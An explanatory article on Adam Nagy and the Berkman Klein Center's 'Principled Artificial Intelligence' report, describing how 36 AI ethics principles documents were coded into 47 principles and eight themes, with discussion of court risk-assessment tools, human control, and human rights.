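# Adam Nagy and the "Principled Artificial Intelligence" mapping of AI ethics principles

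## Who is Adam Nagy, and what did Nagy work on at the Berkman Klein Center?

Adam Nagy worked as a project coordinator at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University, and co-wrote *Principled Artificial Intelligence* with four others. The report (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compares 36 statements of ethical principles for artificial intelligence from governments, companies and other bodies, and finds a growing consensus around eight themes, including privacy and safety. It came out in January 2020, when such statements had been multiplying for several years, and gave policymakers and scholars one place to look them up. By July 2026 it had close to 31,000 downloads on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, enough to place it among the site's 200 highest-ranked papers, though downloads don't show how many people read it.

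### The Center and its AI initiative

The Center began in 1997 with a gift from Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman and took its present name in 2016 after a gift from Michael R. Klein, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Year in Review 2018–2019*. Professors from Harvard's schools of law, business, design and engineering sit on its board. The Center does research, runs courses, builds software for studying the internet, and houses the Cyberlaw Clinic, where Harvard law students do free legal work for clients under supervision. Jessica Fjeld, the report's lead author, was the Clinic's assistant director. Fjeld also represented the Center on the board of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics, investors and advocacy groups concerned with human rights in the technology sector.

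Much of the Center's work on AI in these years was part of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which it ran with the MIT Media Lab. The initiative was both a research programme and a philanthropic fund that supported outside projects as well as its own. One of its tracks dealt with news and misinformation. Another, on global governance, advised an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The group proposed a set of AI principles that 42 countries adopted. During the same period, people on the Center's staff were collecting the AI principles that other groups had produced. A third track, Algorithms and Justice, studied how governments use automated tools to make decisions about people, especially in criminal courts.

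### What a principles document is

An organisation publishes a principles document to set out how AI in general should be developed, deployed and governed. Some are a single technology company's guidelines for its own products. Others come from coalitions of companies and campaigners, or form one chapter of a government's national AI strategy. A typical document might commit its publisher to explaining automated decisions or letting people appeal against them.

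Lawyers class most such texts as soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct without being legally binding. A company that breaks its own AI principles may have to answer to its staff, its customers and the press, but the breach alone gives nobody a legal case, whereas a regulator or a court can act on a breach of statute. Soft law can become binding if a legislature copies the wording into a statute or a public agency writes it into a contract. Until then, its force depends on how willing its publisher is to follow it.

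Many sets of AI principles appeared between 2016 and 2019, partly because AI systems were spreading quickly and the public was growing uneasy about technology companies. Urs Gasser, then the Center's executive director, wrote in its review of 2018–2019 that the year had arguably been a watershed for public awareness, and named privacy violations, election interference and the debate over whether AI could be ethical. Another reason is that principles are relatively easy to write. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) describes writing them as in many ways the easiest step, one that takes little effort and commits an organisation to little. It is harder to settle what "justice" or "explainability" requires in a particular hospital or courtroom, and then to build an organisation that can deliver it. This second explanation seems to fit both companies that were copying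 others and cautious ministries, though it rests on plausibility. It would not by itself explain why advocacy groups, which had few AI systems of their own to defend, wrote principles too.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) called the large number of AI ethics proposals "principle proliferation" and warned that it could overwhelm and confuse the people the proposals were meant to guide.

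### How the report began

Fjeld had run into the same trouble a year earlier. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Fjeld recalled that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to arrive every other day, and that they piled up in browser tabs and printouts. The documents shared a vocabulary, but Fjeld could not tell by skimming how alike they were or which ones were outliers. "I felt the need for some kind of yardstick pretty viscerally," Fjeld said. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020), Fjeld remembered the documents "coming out hot and heavy" from companies, governments and advocacy groups.

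A promise of fairness may mean in one document that a system must not discriminate by race, and in another that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Someone who reads the two a week apart can easily remember the shared word and forget the difference. The yardstick for comparing them is a fixed set of categories applied to every document.

The Cyberlaw Clinic announced a first version on its blog on June 7, 2019, in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (hhilligoss, 2019). The username evidently belongs to Hannah Hilligoss, another of the report's authors. According to the post, the team wanted to know whether the documents diverged wildly or had enough in common to suggest that norms were emerging, and whether documents that started from ethics differed in content from those that started from human rights law. The draft map covered 32 documents. The team promised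 the final map, the dataset and a white paper for that summer, but the white paper didn't come out until January 2020. It covered 36 documents.

### Who did what

The five authors are Fjeld, Nele Achten, Hilligoss, Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar. The names after Fjeld's are in alphabetical order, so Nagy's fourth place doesn't indicate how much Nagy contributed. SSRN lists Achten, Hilligoss and Srikumar with student affiliations, and Fjeld and Nagy only with the Center.

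The report lists Nagy as a project coordinator. This was probably a job title at the Center rather than a role in the mapping, since Nagy already held it in December 2018, in connection with an unrelated paper. The title doesn't show whether Nagy read and sorted documents, drafted text, kept the project on schedule, or did all of these.

It is also unclear when Nagy joined the project. The June 2019 announcement uses "we" and gives Fjeld as the contact, but doesn't list who made the draft map. Nagy, Fjeld and Hilligoss were all on the Center's staff in 2018–2019, so Nagy could have worked on the draft from the start. But Achten became an affiliate of the Center only in 2019–2020, so the group that made the draft may differ slightly from the group that wrote the final report.

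Nagy's own views on AI are almost entirely undocumented. The interviews about the report are with Fjeld, and no article or talk by Nagy alone sets out Nagy's views. Five people wrote the report, so readers can't safely take any sentence in it as Nagy's personal opinion.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

The other record of Nagy's work is a footnote in *Assessing the Assessments*, where Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues (2018) thanked Nagy, who is not an author of the paper, for "significant substantive comments and feedback". The paper studied how four US states brought risk assessment tools into their criminal courts. It is relevant here because it shows how ideals common in the principles documents, especially fairness and transparency, apply when an official has to buy a tool and a judge has to use it.

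A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, based on facts such as age and earlier convictions. Judges consult the estimate when deciding on bail and pretrial release and, in some places, at sentencing. Supporters hope the tools can replace money bail and reduce the jail population. Critics fear the tools carry racial bias from old police and court records into new decisions.

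In 2011, Kentucky's legislature ordered pretrial release for low-risk defendants, and the state adopted a tool to identify them. Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, later found that release rates had risen more for white defendants than for black ones. The gap arose because judges in counties with a high share of white defendants relaxed their bail practice more than judges elsewhere. Within each county, black and white defendants gained about equally. The tool itself did not cause the gap, so inspecting the software would not reveal it. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits.

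Wisconsin had a different problem, in that it set the rules ten years late. Its courts began to pilot risk tools at sentencing in 2006, without a mandate from the legislature. Several counties chose the LSI-R, while La Crosse County and others used COMPAS, which a private company had designed to help corrections agencies manage cases. In 2016 Eric Loomis, sentenced to six years after a drive-by shooting, argued before the state's Supreme Court that the use of COMPAS had violated due process. Neither Loomis nor the court could see the proprietary algorithm. The court rejected the claim because the score had not been the sole basis for the sentence, but it ordered that any report containing such scores carry a written warning. Judges must now read, among other things, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies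 minority offenders. The warning is binding, unlike a soft-law measure such as a vendor's promise of transparency, which would have left the matter to the vendor.

In California, where counties chose their own tools, nearly a dozen were in use by 2017. Bavitz and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch figures for Santa Cruz County, where judges in 2015 followed 84 percent of the recommendations to detain but only 47 percent of those to release. If judges follow a tool mainly when it recommends detention, it will not reduce the jail population much, however accurate it is. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had worked on a tool since 2010, but it was not yet in use, and local opposition forced the commission to postpone a vote in June 2018. Opponents objected that the tool counted juvenile convictions indefinitely and gave no credit for rehabilitation. The commission had switched from arrest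 data to conviction data to reduce racial disparities, but some of the community groups that testified had never heard about the change.

Bavitz and colleagues used these cases to advise officials. They recommended that states decide early which facts a tool may use, tell judges how much weight to give a score, train judges repeatedly, and publish measures of accuracy and bias. They also wanted states to use their purchasing power to demand openness from developers, whereas Wisconsin had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The paper's most useful point is that transparency, the remedy they prefer, may be necessary for fair outcomes but does not guarantee them, and the Kentucky case supports this well. Four short case studies cannot show that the full list of advice would work, and only the Kentucky case rests on a detailed statistical study of outcomes. Later reporting suggests that few places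 followed the advice on evaluation. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a separate project, interviewed jurisdictions that used such tools. According to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*, none reported a link between the tools and smaller racial disparities, and only a few were trying to measure those disparities.

The paper fits the Algorithms and Justice track, which studied how government institutions use AI and other algorithms in their decisions, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* (2018). The track was also building a database of risk assessment tools. In its 2018–2019 review, the Center said the database was ready to launch and would cover every county in the United States, with information on each tool's development and testing and on relevant court cases. Nagy's job and the footnote make it plausible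 that Nagy worked on the database, but neither the review nor the *Algorithms and Justice* page names the people who built it, and no available record credits Nagy.

In April 2026, after Nagy's staff job had ended, the Berkman Klein Center's *Governance of Technology & the Internet* page listed Nagy as an affiliate, a status the Center gives to people who take part in its work from other institutions. Fjeld is also now an affiliate and is managing director of an organisation called the De|Center, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *People* page.

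*Correction to the paragraph on why so many principles documents appeared: its last sentence came out garbled and should read, "This explanation is plausible for companies and ministries, but it does not by itself explain why advocacy groups, which had few AI systems of their own to defend, wrote principles too."*

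## How did the authors turn 36 documents into 47 principles and eight themes?

Fjeld and colleagues first decided which texts to compare. They required each text to deal with AI in general and to be normative, meaning that it prescribes how people should behave, whether they are one company's engineers or society at large. The publisher did not have to use the word "principles".

Under this definition, the team left out legislation, reports that only describe the risks and benefits of AI, and documents about a single technology. A one-page pledge about AI in general could therefore be included, but detailed rules for facial recognition could not. Because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is legislation, it is not one of the 36 documents, although it has applied since 2018, gives people rights over some automated decisions, and probably changed more companies' behaviour than anything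 in the sample did. It appears only where a principles document borrows from it, for instance by calling for a right to erasure of personal data.

### Choosing the documents

Fjeld and colleagues used purposive sampling rather than trying to collect every set of principles. They deliberately looked for influential documents that differed as much as possible in publisher, place, date and content. According to McAlee, in *Ethics in Action Panel*, the UN Secretary-General's roadmap on digital cooperation counted more than 160 sets worldwide, so 36 documents would be less than a quarter of them. The team limited the sample partly because they wanted a single chart on which readers could compare whole documents side by side, and a chart of 160 would be unreadable.

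The team found candidate documents by using ordinary search engines, following citations and asking colleagues at the Center. A document had to express the views of an organisation rather than one scholar, and its authors had to be fairly senior. For documents from multistakeholder groups, which bring together companies, academics, campaigners and others, the team also wanted a broad range of experts to have been involved. The team could handle documents in English, Chinese, French, German and Spanish.

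Governments published 13 of the documents in the final sample, the private sector 8, multistakeholder groups 7, civil society organisations 5 and intergovernmental bodies 3. Comparisons between groups this small are unreliable. Each intergovernmental document makes up a third of its group, and two of the three, from the OECD and the G20, have identical texts.

A purposive sample also has no margin of error, so if 32 of these 36 documents contain some principle, applying that proportion to the other hundred or more would be a guess.

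### From passages to principles

After the team accepted a document, one member read it and coded it by hand, using judgment to assign its passages to categories. The team built the list of categories from the documents themselves and settled it after about twenty of them. Documents added later had to fit that list.

To see what the coder had to decide, suppose a document says that a bank must tell customers when an algorithm has refused them a loan, and must let them ask a person to review the refusal. The first requirement matches "notification when AI makes a decision about an individual", a principle under the transparency theme. The second matches "human review of automated decision", under human control. But asking for a review is also a kind of appeal, and "ability to appeal" is a separate principle under accountability. One coder might record two principles and another three, and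 both choices would be reasonable.

Because only one person coded each document, nobody can calculate how often two coders would have agreed. Team discussions may have resolved some of the differences between coders, but a gap of one or two documents between two principles could easily result from which coder read which document.

The last step was to sort the 47 principles into eight themes. The themes differ a good deal in size:

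| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 10 | impact assessments, ability to appeal |
| Privacy | 8 | consent, privacy by design |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | explainability, regular reporting |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | non-discrimination and the prevention of bias, inclusiveness in design |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | accuracy, scientific integrity |
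| Safety and security | 4 | predictability, security by design |
| Human control of technology | 3 | human review of automated decision, ability to opt out |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | access to technology, leveraged to benefit society |

The authors could have grouped the principles differently. If they had put "ability to appeal" under human control, the number of documents containing that principle would be the same, but the totals for its old and new themes might change. The figures for single principles therefore depend less on how the principles were grouped than the figures for themes do.

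### One principle is enough

A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of the theme's principles. Theme coverage, the share of the 36 documents that count towards a theme, is therefore at least as high as the share that contain the theme's most common principle, and it is often higher.

All 36 documents address fairness and non-discrimination as the authors define the theme, so its coverage is 100 percent. Its most common principle, non-discrimination and the prevention of bias, appears in 32 of them (89 percent). The other four count towards the theme because they contain something else from it, which could be a call to spread the benefits of AI widely. Quoting only the 100 percent figure can easily give the false impression that every document opposes discrimination.

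The rule also favours themes with more principles. If every principle appeared in 15 percent of documents, independently of the others, a theme with three principles would have a coverage of 1 − 0.85³, about 39 percent. A theme with ten would reach 1 − 0.85¹⁰, about 80 percent, even though each of its principles was no more common. Real principles tend to appear together, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

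The four themes with the most principles also have the highest coverage. The counting rule is probably part of the reason. The other part is probably that the principles came from the documents, so a subject that many documents discuss at length would tend to have both more principles and more coverage. Theme coverage alone can't separate these two explanations. A fairer test would compare the most common principle in each theme, or count only documents with at least two principles from a theme.

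### How to read the wheel

The authors published their results as a large wheel-shaped chart along with the written report. Each spoke represents a document and is labelled with its publisher, date and place of origin. The wheel has 35 spokes for 36 documents because the OECD and G20 texts are identical and share a spoke, but the authors count the two separately in the percentages.

The double counting makes little difference to the percentages. If the shared text contains the non-discrimination principle, counting it once would give 31 of 35 documents, which still rounds to 89 percent. Counting it twice makes some sense because two organisations endorsed it, but counting it once is better for measuring how often people arrived at the same idea separately.

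Nine rings cross the spokes. Eight of them stand for the themes, and the size of the dot where a ring meets a spoke shows what share of that theme's principles the document contains. On the ninth ring, a diamond means that the document refers to human rights, and a star means that it uses international human rights law as its overall framework.

Dots are only comparable within a ring, where they all show shares of the same set of principles. A hypothetical document that contains two principles from human control and two from accountability would have a 67 percent dot for human control, which has three principles, and a 20 percent dot for accountability, which has ten. On the wheel, the document would appear to emphasize human control far more, though it contains the same number of principles from each theme.

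Even within a ring, a dot's size shows how many principles a document mentions, not how much it says about them. A document that mentions eight privacy principles in one sentence would get a bigger dot than one that spends twenty pages on consent. The dot also doesn't reflect how firmly a publisher commits itself, since "we will" and "we should consider" can both count as a mention.

### What changed after the draft

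The draft wheel of June 2019 already had the final eight themes. hhilligoss explained that the team had collected up to 80 data points for each of the draft's 32 documents, including its principles, intended audience and geographical scope. The G20's text was one of the later additions, because the G20's ministers only adopted it on the weekend after the draft came out.

In the seven months between the draft and the final version, the number of documents found to refer to human rights rose by more than the four added documents can explain. In the draft, just under half of the documents referred to human rights, which means 15 at most. In the final version the share was 64 percent, or 23 documents, according to VentureBeat's *Meta analysis shows AI ethics principles emphasize human rights*. Even if all four added documents referred to human rights, the total would have risen only to 19. So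 the team must have recoded some documents, changed what counted as a reference, or replaced part of the sample. A second, closer reading may have found references that the first one missed.

Some people who saw the draft complained that sustainability was missing. The authors did not give it its own theme in the final version, but the 47 principles include "environmental responsibility", under accountability. A document whose only demand on developers is that they limit their systems' energy use therefore counts towards accountability, and its dot looks the same as that of a document whose only demand is for audits. The wheel doesn't show what the documents say about the environment, so readers who want to know have to consult the written report.

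### Limits the authors admit

The team found no documents from Africa, though it understood that some African governments might be working on national AI strategies. The authors also warn of network bias. Principles documents often circulate through newsletters and mailing lists, and the team heard of some by word of mouth, so it was more likely to include documents that people around Harvard were discussing. Ryan Budish, an assistant research director at the Center, belonged to the expert group that proposed the OECD's principles, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *In Principle and in Practice* (2020). Any such survey would surely include the OECD text, but contacts of this kind could determine whether the team saw less famous documents.

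Fjeld returned to the problem at a University of Notre Dame panel in April 2021. The team was multilingual and tried to find documents from many regions, but organisations from North America and Europe dominated the sample, with East Asia some way behind. McAlee reported Fjeld as saying that "vast regions of the world" that AI is likely to affect heavily were poorly represented.

Adding a few African or Latin American documents would not fully solve this, because the early documents also shaped the categories. Most of the texts the team used to build its list came from the United States and the EU. The authors' own example of a poor fit is a principle of fair competition in Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019). Under this principle, a country or company with a dominant share of AI resources must not use its position to collect data unfairly or compete unfairly. The principle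 shares the word "fair" with the fairness theme, but that theme is about how AI systems treat people, and none of the 47 principles is about market power. The wheel also has no mark for passages that matched no category, so readers can't see how much the coders forced into ill-fitting categories or left out.

Other speakers on the Notre Dame panel gave reasons to think a different sample would have produced different categories. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, said that the global north concentrates on principles and how to implement them, while the global south concentrates on inclusion and education. Steibel gave the example of Brazil, where 30 percent of people had no internet access, 40 percent had no bank account, and facial recognition might let some of them use services that now exclude them. The map has principles for inclusiveness and access to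 technology, but a list built mainly from Brazilian, Kenyan and Indonesian texts seems quite likely to have made inclusion a theme of its own, though this is impossible to know.

John Havens of the IEEE, an engineering association, described how one publisher dealt with a similar problem. After commenters found the first draft of its AI ethics document very Western, the committee added material on Shinto, Ubuntu and other traditions. While a publisher can do that by writing another chapter, Fjeld's team would have had to change its list and then reread every document.

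### The missing dataset, and who used the map

No public copy of the promised dataset seems to have appeared, and the Center's page for the final report doesn't mention one. Outsiders can look up most of the 36 documents and compare them with the wheel, but they can't see which passage led to which tick. This makes the human rights discrepancy hard to resolve and judgments like the one about loan refusals impossible to check. The team behind a comparable survey posted its data openly, as Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues describe in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so publication was feasible.

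The clearest examples of people reusing the map come from the press and public events. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, listed Fjeld and colleagues' work on its MediaWell portal on January 16, 2020, but oddly credited only Fjeld and Nagy. The Berkman Klein Center's list of press coverage dates VentureBeat's article to the next day. The article described the eight themes, then the principles under the theme "promotion of human values".

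The VentureBeat article also misread the map. It took the label "access to technology" as evidence that the AI field widely and explicitly treats such access as a human value. A label on the map only shows that the authors made a category for the idea. The written report gives the percentage of documents that contain it.

Fjeld and Budish discussed the map in a public online talk in March 2020, and Fjeld presented it again at Notre Dame. The SSRN page for Fjeld and colleagues' paper had more than 76,000 views by July 2026, so lecturers and officials have probably used the map too, but documented cases are hard to find.

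## What do the documents say about the eight themes and human rights?

Fjeld and colleagues found broad agreement about which topics matter. All 36 documents touch on fairness, and all but one on privacy. The two least common themes each appear in 25 documents. A document counts towards a theme if it includes just one of the theme's principles, so these figures are the map's most generous measure of agreement.

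| Theme | What it asks for | Theme coverage | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | AI treats people without unjust bias and benefits many groups | 100% | 36 |
| Privacy | Organisations protect personal data and give people some say over its use | 97% | 35 |
| Accountability | Someone answers for a system's effects and offers a remedy for harm | 97% | 35 |
| Transparency and explainability | People can find out where AI is in use and how it reaches its results | 94% | 34 |
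| Safety and security | Systems work as intended and resist attack | 81% | 29 |
| Professional responsibility | Those who build and deploy AI take care, consult others and think ahead | 78% | 28 |
| Human control of technology | Important decisions stay open to human intervention | 69% | 25 |
| Promotion of human values | AI serves human well-being | 69% | 25 |

### Broad ideals and specific duties

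The documents agree much less on individual principles than on the eight themes. Only 13 of the 47 principles appear in more than half of the documents, by a provisional count from the published percentages.

Privacy shows the drop most clearly. The general principle appears in 33 of the documents (92 percent), but the right to erasure, which lets people have their personal data deleted, appears in only two (6 percent). Almost any organisation can endorse privacy in general, because the word leaves open what it has to do. Erasure is a specific demand and can be expensive to meet. For example, deleting someone's record from a database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

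A publisher may have left out a principle without opposing it. A European ministry might have omitted the right to erasure because the General Data Protection Regulation already guaranteed it, while a company elsewhere might have omitted it to avoid the cost. Some publishers probably wanted a short document. The percentages don't distinguish between these cases, so they are better evidence of what publishers chose to emphasize than of what they would accept.

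### Safety and security

The theme of safety and security covers two different problems. Safety, a principle in 61 percent of the documents, means that a system works as intended without causing harm. Security, which appears in 67 percent, means that a system resists outside threats. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign in heavy rain has a safety problem, and one that a stranger can steer remotely has a security problem.

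Most documents that include safety or security include both. The percentages correspond to 22 documents for safety and 24 for security, but only 29 documents count towards the theme, so at least 17 must include both.

The theme's other two principles are more technical. Predictability means that a system's outputs should be consistent with its inputs. This helps with safety, because operators can plan around behaviour they can anticipate, and with security, because a sudden change in behaviour may be a sign of tampering. Security by design means that developers should build in protections from the start instead of adding them after a breach. A company can promise security without promising this, for instance by relying on a team that fixes weaknesses as outsiders report them.

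The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), one of the 36 documents, has separate clauses for safety and security. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, presented the guidelines at an international conference of privacy regulators in Brussels. One clause requires institutions to assess risks to public safety and put controls in place, and another requires them to secure their systems against cyberattack. The safety clause covers only AI that directs or controls physical devices, so it would apply to a delivery robot but not to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A separate clause requiring accurate and reliable decisions might cover the chatbot.

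### Three kinds of human control

The theme of human control has three principles, and they differ a great deal in what they give to the person affected.

The most common of these principles is a general ability for people to intervene in what an AI system does, which appears in 64 percent of the documents. It doesn't specify who intervenes, so an engineer at the company that owns the system could satisfy it, even if the people the system affects never hear of that engineer.

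Human review of automated decisions appears in 12 of the 36 documents (33 percent). It gives the person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, the right to have a human review it. More than half of the 25 documents that deal with human control don't include this principle.

The ability to opt out appears in three documents (8 percent). It goes further than review because the applicant can refuse an automated decision in advance instead of contesting a bad result afterward. It is also the most expensive of the three for an institution, which has to keep staff who can do the work without the system. That may be why so few publishers included it.

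The Public Voice's guidelines include a right to "a final determination made by a person", but the Public Voice interpreted this right loosely in its explanatory memorandum. It accepted that a person cannot decide each move of a self-driving car beforehand, and asked instead for a person to assess the outcome when an automated system fails. That is a sensible reading, but it is closer to a right to an investigation than the right to a human decision that the wording suggests.

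Human review also doesn't guarantee a better decision than the machine's. Judges in Santa Cruz County overruled their risk tool far more readily when it recommended release, yet they would fully satisfy this principle.

### The duty to switch a system off

The last of the Public Voice's twelve guidelines is the firmest commitment on human control. It gives any institution that has set up an AI system "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system" once human control is no longer possible, with no exception for profitable or useful systems. Most language about human control describes a power that people ought to keep, but this guideline covers what an institution must do if it has lost that power.

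The timing of the duty is a weakness, because it begins only when control has already gone, and by then switching the system off may be difficult or impossible. In a September 2018 draft on the website of EPIC, an American privacy organisation that promoted the guidelines, the duty applied if the institution "will lose control of the system". An institution that saw the loss coming would have had to act while it could still do so easily. The final wording is easier to apply, since nobody has to prove a prediction, but it only works if the institution has already built a reliable way to shut the system down.

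Another clause partly fills this gap by allowing an institution to deploy a system only after an adequate evaluation of its risks. The Public Voice explained in the memorandum that a project should not go ahead if the evaluation reveals substantial risks. An institution that took both clauses seriously would rarely have to terminate a system.

According to EPIC (2018), more than 200 experts and 50 organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, endorsed the guidelines. EPIC also urged the National Science Foundation to enforce them in the AI projects it funds. That would have made the duty to terminate, which is otherwise only soft law, a condition of public funding.

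### Where catastrophic risk appears on the map

Fjeld and colleagues put catastrophic risk under professional responsibility rather than safety and security, where readers from the field of AI safety may look for it. It belongs to a principle called "consideration of long term effects", which also includes passages on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. This principle appears in 12 of the documents (33 percent).

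The *Asilomar AI Principles*, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017 after a conference in California, are the best-known example of such language. They say that catastrophic or existential risks should be met with planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact, and that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

The placement makes some sense, because the safety principle is mostly about whether a given product works, while the people who build AI have to think about distant consequences before any product exists. But it also means that the 81 percent coverage for safety and security doesn't measure how many publishers worried about catastrophe. The 33 percent figure for long-term effects is closer, but it is probably too high, because a publisher can consider long-term effects by writing about jobs or social change without mentioning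 disaster.

The placement also separates catastrophic risk from human control. An AI system that people can no longer stop is one of the main scenarios behind worries about superintelligence, and the Public Voice's termination clause addresses that situation. But the clause comes from a tradition of privacy and consumer rights, and the memorandum describes it as the "ultimate statement of accountability". People with different fears about AI had arrived at similar demands, which a reader who looks at one theme at a time could easily miss.

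### Who refers to human rights

Twenty-three documents mention human rights, but only five use them as a framework for the whole text. In the other 18, human rights are one consideration among several, and the mention may be as short as a phrase in a preamble.

The advocacy group Access Now wrote one of the five. In *Human rights matter in the AI debate*, the group complained that people trying to prevent harm from AI had focused on ethics while "paying scant attention to human rights". The map supports this complaint if attention means basing a document on human rights law, but not if it means only mentioning human rights.

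Human rights appear in seven of the eight private-sector documents, four of the five from civil society, two of the three from intergovernmental bodies, four of the seven from multistakeholder groups, and only six of the 13 from governments. Fjeld and colleagues had expected companies to mention human rights less often than governments, since human rights law is mainly about what states owe to people.

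One likely reason is that companies already had a text to borrow from. In 2011 the United Nations endorsed its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which ask companies to look for harm to human rights in their own operations, prevent it where they can, and offer a remedy where they can't. Filippo Raso, who studied AI and human rights at Harvard, argued in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights* that this text "takes center stage" in defining companies' human rights responsibilities, whatever their national law requires. Mentioning human rights also commits a company to fairly little, because the Guiding Principles aren't legally binding.

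Many governments published their principles as part of national strategies, which are largely plans for economic growth. The French and Indian strategy papers of 2018 were each more than 100 pages long and barely mentioned human rights. In the European Union, an expert group drew up ethics guidelines that were also meant to promote European innovation. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* suggests that the language of ethics may have seemed more encouraging for that purpose than talk of protecting rights. A less critical explanation is that governments saw no need to repeat obligations that already bound them.

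The gap these explanations address may be largely due to chance. If the company and government documents had been random samples from two groups that mention human rights equally often, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. They were not random samples, so the real uncertainty is greater. VentureBeat saw the result as an encouraging sign that companies were not thinking only about profit, at least on paper. That qualification matters because the map records only what the documents mention, not what the companies went on to do.

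### Should human rights be the basis?

Hannah Hilligoss, who co-wrote the map, had already addressed this question in *It’s not enough for AI to be “ethical”* (Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso, 2018). The essay, published in October 2018, argued that AI must respect rights as well as be ethical, and that human rights deserve "pride of place among the navigational aids" for developing it. It drew on *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), a longer study that the three had published a month earlier with two colleagues.

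Adam Nagy had a small part in that study, whose acknowledgements list Nagy among the "interns and research assistants" who helped finalise the text. Nagy was also acknowledged in the 2018 paper on risk assessment by Bavitz and colleagues. The acknowledgement in the study shows that Nagy had worked on AI and human rights before the mapping appeared, but it doesn't show whether Nagy agreed with the study's argument.

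Part of the case for human rights is that governments have already negotiated treaties, courts have applied them to particular disputes, and UN committees have published interpretations. A company can consult decades of decisions on what the right to equality requires, whereas it would have to define "fairness" itself or adopt a philosopher's definition. Human rights law also specifies who has which obligations. States must respect rights themselves and stop companies from abusing them, and people whose rights have been violated are entitled to a remedy.

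Raso and colleagues noted the limits of human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a non-binding resolution, although Canada and many other states hold that the UN Charter, which is binding, obliges them to observe it. Two later treaties bind the states that ratified them. The treaty on civil and political rights applies in full at once, while the one on economic, social and cultural rights lets states fulfil those rights gradually, as their resources allow. Companies, which build most AI, have only the non-binding Guiding Principles. The argument that rights are law while ethics is just goodwill is therefore strong for governments but much weaker for technology firms, unless a state passes legislation that binds them.

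The study also offered a method in which an investigator first works out how well an institution respects rights without AI, and then asks what changes when AI is introduced. Courts jailed people unfairly long before risk scores existed, so the software is not to blame for every unfair detention. If a tool reduces the number of such detentions, its effect on human rights is positive even though some remain. But the effect may differ between groups. A risk score could spare many defendants from the majority population needless jail time while increasing mistaken detentions among minorities. Raso and colleagues could describe this result precisely in the language of rights, but it is harder to decide whether a court should keep using such a tool.

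The philosopher Cansu Canca (2019) based an objection on this kind of difficulty in *AI & Global Governance*, using the study's own example of AI that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves the right to life, but building the system requires large amounts of patient data, and collecting it threatens the right to privacy. If engineers can fully protect the data, the conflict disappears, and any ethical theory would approve. If they can't, someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for how many lives, and the Universal Declaration contains no rule for that. Canca pointed out that Raso and colleagues had listed such conflicts without resolving them. Ethical theories at least give people a way to proceed. A utilitarian would compare the harms, a Kantian would ask what patients had consented to, and a theorist of justice would ask which groups gain and which lose.

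The objection works well against the Declaration, which is a short list of rights, but less well against human rights law as a whole. Courts regularly deal with conflicts between rights, usually by asking whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, and whether its harm is proportionate to its benefit. A court could ask the same about a hospital that wanted patient records for training. Canca could fairly reply that "proportionate" is itself a moral judgment and that judges need ethical reasoning to make it. But ethical theories also conflict. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about the hospital, and neither theory settles which of them to follow. A court can at least end the dispute with a binding decision.

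Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, treats ethics and human rights as complementary and holds that neither can replace the other. Both sides held views close to this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted AI to respect rights in addition to being ethical, and Canca thought the Declaration was a good tool for spotting problems. They disagreed mainly about whether ethics or human rights should guide people when a choice is hard. The 18 documents that mention human rights without using them as a framework mostly leave that question open.

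## Does the agreement hold up against other surveys and later events?

Fjeld and colleagues observed that the newer documents in their sample tended to cover all eight themes. They took this as a sign that the debate was beginning to converge, at least among the communities that write such documents, and suggested that the themes might form a "normative core" for principle-based AI governance. In a 2020 interview with the Berkman Klein Center about the report, Fjeld pointed to "such a convergence around general themes".

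### Are the newer documents broader?

As evidence, "Principled Artificial Intelligence" refers readers to the wheel, where every spoke carries a date. The paper doesn't count themes by year, and its coverage figures can't replace such a count because they are totals for the whole sample. Those totals imply that the average document covers about 6.9 of the eight themes, but the number of documents covering all eight could be anything from 0 to 25. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic wrote of the June 2019 draft that many documents addressed all eight themes and that every one addressed at least a few. This makes it unlikely that the number covering all eight is near zero, but it also shows that broad coverage was common before the last documents came in.

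The 36 documents cover an average of 6.9 of the eight themes, so the average can't rise much. A theme is missing in 41 cases, and 22 of those involve human control or the promotion of human values. If newer documents are more complete, the most likely reason is that they include something on one of those two subjects, and a single sentence could be enough to count as coverage.

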